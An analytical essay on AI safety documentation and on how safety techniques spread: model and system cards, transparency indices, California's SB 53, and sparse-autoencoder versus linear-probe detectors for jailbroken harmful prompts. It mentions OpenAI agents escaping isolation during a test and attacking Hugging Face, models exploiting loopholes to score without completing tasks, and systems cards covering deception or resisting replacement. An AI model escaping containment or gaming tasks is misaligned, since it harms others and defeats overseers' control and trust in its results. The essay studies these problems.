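| Ethical considerations | The people in the photos are public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
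| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. This share of wrong labels, the false discovery rate, depends on how often people smile as well as on the detector. Suppose that in every group the detector sees a smile on 8 percent of unsmiling faces and misses 8 percent of real smiles. If half of a group is smiling, the false discovery rate is

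(0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.92) = 8%.

If only 35 percent are smiling, it is

(0.65 × 0.08) / (0.65 × 0.08 + 0.35 × 0.92) ≈ 14%.

A detector that makes the same errors with everyone could therefore look worse for older men because fewer of them smile in the photographs. Readers can check for this because the card gives all four error rates for each group.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who fill it in, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

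### The front page of every repository

Google published its first public model cards in late 2019, for face and object detection tools that it offered to other businesses. The practice reached many more developers through Hugging Face. Each model on that site has a repository, or folder of files, and the site displays its README.md file as the front page. Hugging Face treats this file as the model card and publishes guidelines for writing it, which made cards easy to try. If a developer skips the card, the front page is blank, so visitors can easily notice that it is missing.

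In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | The 100 most downloaded models with cards |
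|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7 percent of all repositories had a card with a limitations section (0.43 × 0.174). When developers reported test results, they usually gave a single average for the whole test set. Model cards had spread, but few included the breakdown of results by group that Mitchell and colleagues most wanted. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while every other section except environmental impact was becoming rarer.

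Of the few environmental sections, 542 out of 639 matched a template from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically. A section can evidently spread without developers thinking about it. Researchers have tried to use this. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) studied nudges to card writers, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write the card. The second paper also cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Automatic writing might fill those gaps, but it can't supply results for tests that developers haven't run.

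A smaller audit suggests that the imbalance has lasted. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60 percent covered uses the model was not meant for, and about 20 percent covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested interpretability only as an optional extra, so its low figure is a less serious failing. The two audits used different samples and categories, so they can't show whether cards improved between 2022 and 2025.

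### Did better cards bring more downloads?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, then compared the change with that of 92 similar models whose cards they had left alone:

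effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models).

The subtraction removes anything that affects all models alike, such as a busy month for the whole site.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29 percent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2 percent, slightly less than the comparison group's 2.4 percent. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it is a poor explanation for the difference. Better cards may raise downloads, but the sample is too small to establish by how much.

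If cards increased downloads, developers would have a selfish reason to spend 40 minutes writing one, but the increase would not show that cards make AI safer. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards partly to discourage people from using models for unsuitable purposes, so a good card should sometimes reduce downloads. A better experiment would measure whether fewer people choose a model for a task that its card advises against.

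### From fairness to dangerous capabilities

OpenAI began publishing system cards in 2022, starting with one for its image generator DALL·E 2. The change from "model" to "system" reflects a difference in what companies release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, covers a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each question.

The documents also became much longer. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind two pages at most, but Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long. Much of it concerned alignment, including whether the models would deceive people or resist replacement. Both companies kept publishing system cards in 2026.

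Dangerous capabilities and alignment have largely replaced fairness between groups as the main subject of model and system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, follows the company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared AI ethics guidelines with ten cards and with earlier studies of many more. Developers mostly wrote about capabilities and reliability, and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes separate "Fairness Cards", although fairness was the original purpose of the model card.

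Part of the reason is technical. A smile detector performs one task, so its developers can list the groups whose faces it will examine. People use a general chatbot for so many purposes that no short list of groups and error rates could cover them. Government demands also changed. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their most powerful new models, covering dangerous capabilities and adversarial tests but also fairness and bias.

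Developers have kept the public record of a model's tests and limits and added a great deal to it. But most of them, including the thousands on Hugging Face who never built a dangerous model, dropped the breakdown of results by group early on. Whether the original practice survived therefore depends on which of these one considers its core.

The long cards also have gaps. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as isolation, access checks and logging. Isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. A reader who studied only the model's test scores would have learned little about that risk.

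### Less disclosure in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and effects on society. It covers much more than cards, but it is the best available record of disclosure over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

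| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the criteria in 2025 and added new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. The new companies can't account for the losses in the table, but stricter or different criteria might. Some disclosures also clearly stopped. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which in Rogers's terms is discontinuance.

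IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The three top companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. The index also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

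### Practices for display

A much older theory explains why a company might aim for the middle. Researchers keep finding that daily work in organisations doesn't follow their many formal rules and programmes. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations have these rules and programmes because society expects them of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the practices work.

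Meyer and Rowan call these expectations "myths" because people take them for granted without checking the results. A practice adopted for legitimacy often gets in the way of efficient work. The organisation can then keep the practice on paper while staff carry on as before. This can last only if outsiders rely on good faith instead of inspection.

A model card suits this kind of adoption because it is public, cheap compared with training a model, and hard for readers to check. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 index, gives a small example from the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The card has a section on training data, but readers learn almost nothing from it. OpenAI describes the data there as "diverse datasets" drawn from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. The index gave this description zero points for explaining how OpenAI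 acquired the data.

A section can be vague even when the work behind it is careful. OpenAI may keep excellent records of its data and withhold them from competitors or from people who might sue. Meyer and Rowan's theory concerns a gap between what an organisation displays and what it does, and outsiders cannot tell from a card alone whether that gap exists.

### Two cards missing in 2025

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing a card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that Google had promised such reports at the White House and made similar promises to the G7 and at the Seoul summit. Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

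The six-page card appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. He thought Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results until the full release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports Google's response that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The model was still a preview, and in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promises a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. This policy is coherent, but the public could already use the preview, so people were exposed to any risks before they could read about them.

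OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models did beat it on many benchmarks, and the company published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) two days later. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a card.

It is unclear whether the White House pledge covered GPT-4.1. The pledge applied to models more powerful than the state of the art "at the time", and GPT-4.1 probably qualified if that means July 2023, but not if it means the day of release. The missing tests could have been useful either way, since Anthropic's tests in the summer after its release found GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests.

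These cases only partly fit Meyer and Rowan's theory. A company that wanted a card purely for show should have published a thin one on time, because a late card brings bad publicity instead of legitimacy. Google's was thin, as the theory predicts, but also late. Competition may have made even a small delay in releasing the model harmful to Google, or looking careful about safety may have become less valuable because the Trump administration had just promised lighter regulation.

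The replies suggest that the expectation still had some force. Google said its card was coming, and OpenAI said this particular model didn't need one, but neither company argued that cards were pointless. A narrow definition of which releases need a card lets a company skip the practice without openly abandoning it.

Short updates can be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most safety measures because those measures had hardly changed. Short updates are also risky because a modified model can behave very differently from the one its developer documented, as Bankston observed about Google's policy.

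### From custom to legal duty

Bankston wanted lawmakers to impose transparency requirements that companies couldn't avoid. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that California's Senate Bill 53 would become such a requirement (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The announcement credits a group of experts convened by the governor and doesn't establish that the missing cards played any part.

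The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places extra duties on developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers must publish a transparency report before they launch or modify a frontier model, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. The law lets them include the required information in a model card or system card.

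SB 53 would have weakened both excuses from 2025. Whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on the computing power used to train it, not on how it compares with the developer's other products. A developer also can't easily postpone the report by calling a public release a preview. Outsiders still can't say whether the law would have covered GPT-4.1 without knowing how much computing power was used to train it.

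The law that made model cards compulsory also reinforces the shift in their content, because it is aimed at catastrophic risks, such as deaths or serious injuries to about 50 people or damage above $1 billion. The problem that inspired model cards, such as a face detector failing for darker-skinned women, is far below those thresholds, so the law doesn't cover it.

Other governments have followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

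In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Providers of models released before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, the subject on which OpenAI's card scored zero. But most of the technical documentation goes to regulators on request or to companies that build on the model, so the public may never see it.

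A legal duty can produce more cards without making them more truthful, which is why inspection matters so much in Meyer and Rowan's account. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on the state to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, describes the law as a first step and calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

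In September 2026, California passed two further laws on independent AI auditors. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives 2029 as the year in which auditors must register, though the governor has since brought some deadlines forward. For now, a developer can comply with the law without an independent check of its card. That may change, because in November the state recommended new legislation with ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

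### Do cards change decisions?

Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks. Although the card follows the decision to release, it could still influence a team's earlier work, because a team that expects to publish an embarrassing result has a reason to fix the problem first.

The paper's other example is a program from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. The original version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine cards might have helped the team find such biases earlier. But users had noticed the problem and the team had corrected it without a card, so the example shows that measuring errors by group is useful without showing that the results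 had to be published.

The same distinction applies to frontier developers. Alignment tests may well have influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they didn't need a public system card to do so. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro can't have helped early users decide whether to rely on the model, because it came out three weeks after they got access.

Internal records could provide better evidence. An auditor could check whether a draft of the card existed before executives approved the release, and whether anyone then changed the launch date, the safeguards or the permitted uses because of something in it. Even a few documented changes would be stronger evidence of influence than the card's length. If a developer's drafts always come after approval and never lead to a change, its cards only report decisions already made.

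David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, complained when he left that the company's launches were too rushed. His complaint is the closest thing to inside testimony on whether writing the reports slowed anything down. He is only one witness, and he was criticising the company's culture rather than its safety reports, but few people were better placed to see their effect.

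## When wider adoption is the wrong goal

If a developer's safety reports never change its decisions, persuading more developers to publish such reports will do little for safety. It could even do harm if readers come to trust a company more than they should. Diffusion researchers have often ignored the possibility that wider adoption could be useless or harmful. They have assumed, usually without saying so, that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without changing it, which Rogers called the pro-innovation bias.

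### How the bias arises

Part of the explanation is that organisations that promote innovations pay for much of the research on how they spread. Iowa's Agricultural Experiment Station paid for the seed corn survey, and the drug company Pfizer sponsored the study of doctors who prescribed tetracycline. Rogers wondered what the field would have looked like if a farmers' organisation and the American Medical Association had paid for the studies instead.

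The evidence also overrepresents successful innovations. Researchers can interview people who adopted an innovation and plot when they did so, but a rejected innovation leaves few traces. Researchers who can choose what to study also tend to pick something that is spreading fast. Rogers thought hybrid corn had set a misleading pattern, because he believed it was profitable for every farmer in the survey, and most innovations don't suit everyone so well.

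AI safety has the same problem. Most public evidence on the adoption of the testing tools Inspect and Petri comes from their makers, and an organisation that tried either tool and stopped using it has little reason to announce it.

### Blaming the non-adopter, and trusting memory

Individual-blame bias is faulting people for not adopting something when the cause lies in the innovation or the system around them. Rogers describes a job programme in Chicago that tried, with little success, to teach unemployed Black men to be punctual. Two psychologists found that only a quarter of the trainees had an alarm clock or wristwatch, and recommended giving them clocks. The programme rejected this as unrealistic, although it could spend thousands of dollars on training.

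A possible case in AI safety is the treatment of Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published safety framework, and calls relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". It also says their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. Where the state sets the rules, the lack of a company framework may reflect who makes safety policy more than how much the company cares. The criticism could still be fair if the rules neglect catastrophic risks, but a researcher would have to compare them with a good framework to know.

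The opposite mistake is to blame a frontier developer's choices entirely on the rules it works under. Such a developer has far more power than a job seeker in Chicago, and it can lobby for or against those rules. If it opposes regulation, it can't convincingly blame a lack of regulation for its own choices. The index recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

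The recall problem affects even researchers who blame nobody. Ryan and Gross asked farmers about decisions that some had made more than ten years earlier. People forget dates, and they may revise their reasons, for example by remembering that they had always expected a successful innovation to work. In 2023, while defending his own work on RLHF, Christiano described how impractical it had seemed to researchers before 2017. He may well be right, but messages from 2017 would be better evidence.

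### Fashions, fads and outside pressure

The pro-innovation bias makes it difficult to ask when organisations adopt practices that don't work well and reject ones that do. *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) addresses both questions by contrasting the usual view, in which organisations freely choose what will help them, with three alternatives. Powerful outsiders may force an organisation to adopt a practice or prevent it from doing so. An organisation that can't tell what works may instead follow a fashion set by outsiders such as consultants, or a fad that spreads as similar organisations copy one another.

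The table compares these ideas with Rogers's account of an informed adopter. The AI examples are interpretations.

| Premise | Rogers's informed adopter | Abrahamson's alternatives | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the adopter | Powerful outsiders may decide | California requires a transparency report |
| What the adopter can judge | Whether the practice seems to help, after trying it and asking others | Too little to judge its effects | A safeguard against a disaster that has never happened |
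| What peers contribute | Their experience of the results | The fact that they have adopted it | A company writes a framework because its rivals have one |
| What outside experts contribute | Information about the practice | A sense of what is in style | Developers adopt whichever kind of test evaluators are discussing |
| Why organisations reject it | It seems to offer them too little | It is out of style, or outsiders oppose it | A useful test loses funding when researchers move to a newer topic |

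The contrast is slightly less sharp than the table suggests. Rogers recognised that adopters often want prestige, and he criticised diffusion models for being too rationalistic. But in his account, talking with peers tends to reduce uncertainty about an innovation, whereas in a fad an organisation may learn only how many others have adopted it.

Abrahamson argued in 1991 that the processes that spread efficient practices may coexist with those that spread inefficient ones. In 1996 he recalled the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's observation that companies swing between centralisation and decentralisation much as hemlines rise and fall. Aksom attributes a stronger claim to this school of thought than Abrahamson made in 1991, namely that organisations adopt innovations primarily for social gain.

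A practice that succeeds in the firms it suits can also spread to firms where it works badly. O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, suggest that late adopters may overlook how their circumstances differ from those of earlier adopters, or copy the practice because they fear that rivals will profit from it. They cite mergers and downsizing as strategies that remained popular despite frequent failure.

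Averages can hide this pattern. Suppose five firms each gain 3 from a practice, and seven later adopters each lose 1. The average gain is

(5 × 3 − 7 × 1) / 12 ≈ 0.67.

O'Neill and colleagues propose a model in which someone who studied average performance would recommend a practice that harmed most of its adopters. They don't test the model on new data, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how often bad practices spread.

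AI safety seems unusually prone to fashion, because developers can't easily observe whether a safeguard has prevented a rare disaster. A safeguard that a company adopts under pressure may still work, so researchers have to measure the company's motives and the safeguard's effects separately.

### A technique that researchers had reason to drop

Sparse autoencoders were among the most popular tools in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a language model's activations (its internal numbers) with a few "features" from a large dictionary:

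activations ≈ a₁ × (feature 1) + a₂ × (feature 2) + …

For any given text, nearly all the weights (a₁, a₂ and so on) are zero. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognise, such as danger or profanity.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of that hope. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a real advance, they should help with a task that mattered for other reasons. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak disguised it, and compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method, a linear probe like the first stage of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers.

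The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, they also turned dangerous-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They expected sparse autoencoders to do better on the new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

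Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Worse, even on the training prompts | Worse, though close in some cases |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
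| Linear probe on activations rebuilt from the features | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

The last row suggests that the sparse autoencoder discarded useful information. The drop of 0.048 means that about one pair in 20 is ranked wrongly, instead of one in 1,000.

One possible objection is that the original sparse autoencoders had not been trained on real chats, but when the team trained them further on chat data, this closed only about half the gap. Another is that the linear probe was so good that nothing could have beaten it by much, but that doesn't explain why the sparse autoencoders did worse.

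A more serious complication is that the features had helped the researchers clean their data. One feature responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing clues like this probably helped the linear probe too, so the scores slightly understate what sparse autoencoders contributed.

The team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept using them to investigate strange behaviour and faulty datasets. It said this result alone would not have justified the change, but other groups had found similar problems when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them.

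### What other researchers found

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several detection tasks and at identifying accidental patterns and poor data. They didn't rule out advantages elsewhere. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on this paper, so the two negative results are not fully independent.

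Other organisations' results with sparse autoencoders were mixed but mostly unfavourable. According to the DeepMind post, Apollo Research found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. Anthropic found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the detector used each feature's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not consistently beat a more advanced probe.

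Later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Real language models may organise information differently, so this figure doesn't carry over directly, but it adds to the doubt about whether the features autoencoders find are what researchers hoped for.

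Published results had been more encouraging than these tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that surprisingly few were negative, and that the promising studies each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against. A technique can therefore look better than it is, without any dishonesty, because its supporters stop looking for competing methods too early.

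DeepMind's decision looks like a reasoned rejection of sparse autoencoders. The team chose a task on which it expected them to do well, tried to fix an obvious weakness and said what might change its mind. Two of the post's authors, János Kramár and Arthur Conmy, later worked on the probes that informed Gemini's safeguards. Someone who counted only the adoption of sparse autoencoders would record a failure, although the company had found a tool that needed less compute and worked better for this purpose.

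Rejecting sparse autoencoders would become a fad if other laboratories dropped them because a team as prestigious as DeepMind's had done so, without checking whether their own tasks were similar.

### When adoption does harm

Rogers's harshest example of harmful diffusion is bottle feeding. Companies advertised infant formula heavily in poor countries, and in many of them the share of bottle-fed babies rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent, a great success by the usual measure of diffusion. But many families diluted the formula because they couldn't afford enough of it, or mixed it with polluted water, and babies died of diarrhoea.

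A safety technique can do harm through false assurance, even if the technique itself works fairly well. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 models are dangerous, and each would cause one accident if the developer ran it without isolation. (The figures are invented.) Isolating every model prevents 80 percent of these accidents, leaving

10 × 0.2 = 2 accidents.

The developer then adopts a test that catches six of the dangerous models, and shelves them. Because it trusts the test, it stops isolating the models that pass. The four dangerous models that the test missed now cause four accidents, twice as many as before. If the developer had kept the isolation, it could have expected 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 accidents.

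Frontier safety frameworks could create this kind of trust. The AI Safety Index says they have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These flaws don't show that a framework has led any developer or government to take fewer precautions. To show that, we would need to know what precautions they would have taken without the framework.

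"Safetywashing" is a different problem, in which a company presents ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to detect tests that make this easy. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to combine them into the single weighted score that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by this score.

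For n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test. Two models' ranks differ by one place each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer could climb this safety ranking just by building a more capable model. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation would be −0.3, and more capable models would not usually score better on safety.

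Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests closely tracked capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, however, more capable models tended to appear more dangerous.

Checking whether safety scores correlate with capability is most useful for identifying scores that can't, by themselves, show that a safety technique worked. A test with a high correlation may still have value, since more capable models may really make fewer false statements, or their developers may also do more safety work. Random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

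### What the adoption data leave out

The available data mostly measure what companies make public. METR's list covers published frameworks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosure. The AI Safety Index is broader, and its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers graded each domain, using their own judgement to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

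*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports that no company scored higher than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The article warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

The information sharing domain has 10 of the 37 indicators. In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a B+ in that domain and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B− each. If the six domains count equally, leaving this one out would change the overall scores only slightly, to about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Google DeepMind, and their ranking would stay the same.

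The larger bias is harder to remove. Axios notes that the grades in every domain rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. A developer with excellent but secret safeguards would therefore score badly, while one with good documents and poor practice could score well. The institute also sends companies a survey to fill the gaps. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. The survey adds new information, but companies supply it themselves and can choose whether to answer.

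The index also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had the highest grade for risk assessment, thanks to its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The grade may have been fair on the evidence available, but a company can earn a good grade by running a wide range of tests even if it doesn't contain the models it is testing.

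Direct tests of models' behaviour give different results from the index. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, one of which measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Google did worse on this test than xAI, which has an F in the index. However, two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they were processing.

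These results can't replace adoption data because they don't show which safeguards produced them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, also had the best scores for not exploiting loopholes, so Ren and colleagues' correlation test would be worth applying to the tracker.

### A study that could find failures

A better study would choose its techniques before anyone knew which would succeed. Researchers could list every new safety technique that appeared in papers over six months, draw 120 at random and track their use at ten developers for three years. The random draw would stop the researchers from favouring techniques that were already popular.

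For each technique, they would record whether a developer had never heard of it, considered and rejected it, tried it, used it fully or dropped it, and why. This matters because rejections often go unrecorded. DeepMind published its result on sparse autoencoders in a collection of informal notes that the researchers had not thought suitable for a paper.

Interviewers would return every three months, while the people involved still remembered the decision, and check their accounts against dated documents. Developers might refuse without a promise to keep the records secret for a few years. Embedded evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could already collect much of this information, if the terms of their access allowed it.

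A separate team would measure whether each technique reduces harm, without knowing who had adopted it. It would compare otherwise identical models with and without the technique, and compare the technique with the best simple alternative. It should also test under conditions like each developer's own. The results might look like this:

| | Some developer fully adopts it | No developer does |
|---|---|---|
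| Reduces harm | 30 | 30 |
| Doesn't reduce harm | 15 | 45 |

The full table shows that developers adopted only half of the techniques that work. A researcher who looked only at the 45 adopted techniques would miss this, and might conclude that developers choose well because two-thirds of those techniques worked. Detecting a difference between adoption rates of 50 and 25 percent takes about 55 techniques in each row, by the earlier formula for comparing two proportions, so 120 would be just enough. If far fewer than half of new techniques work, the researchers would need a larger sample.

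The study could also change what it was measuring. Rogers once collected data while an innovation was still spreading, and the agency promoting it used his early results to change its campaign. Researchers could avoid this by keeping their findings private until the study ended, unless they found that a safeguard already in use was failing dangerously. They would then have to warn the developer and analyze its later decisions about that safeguard separately.
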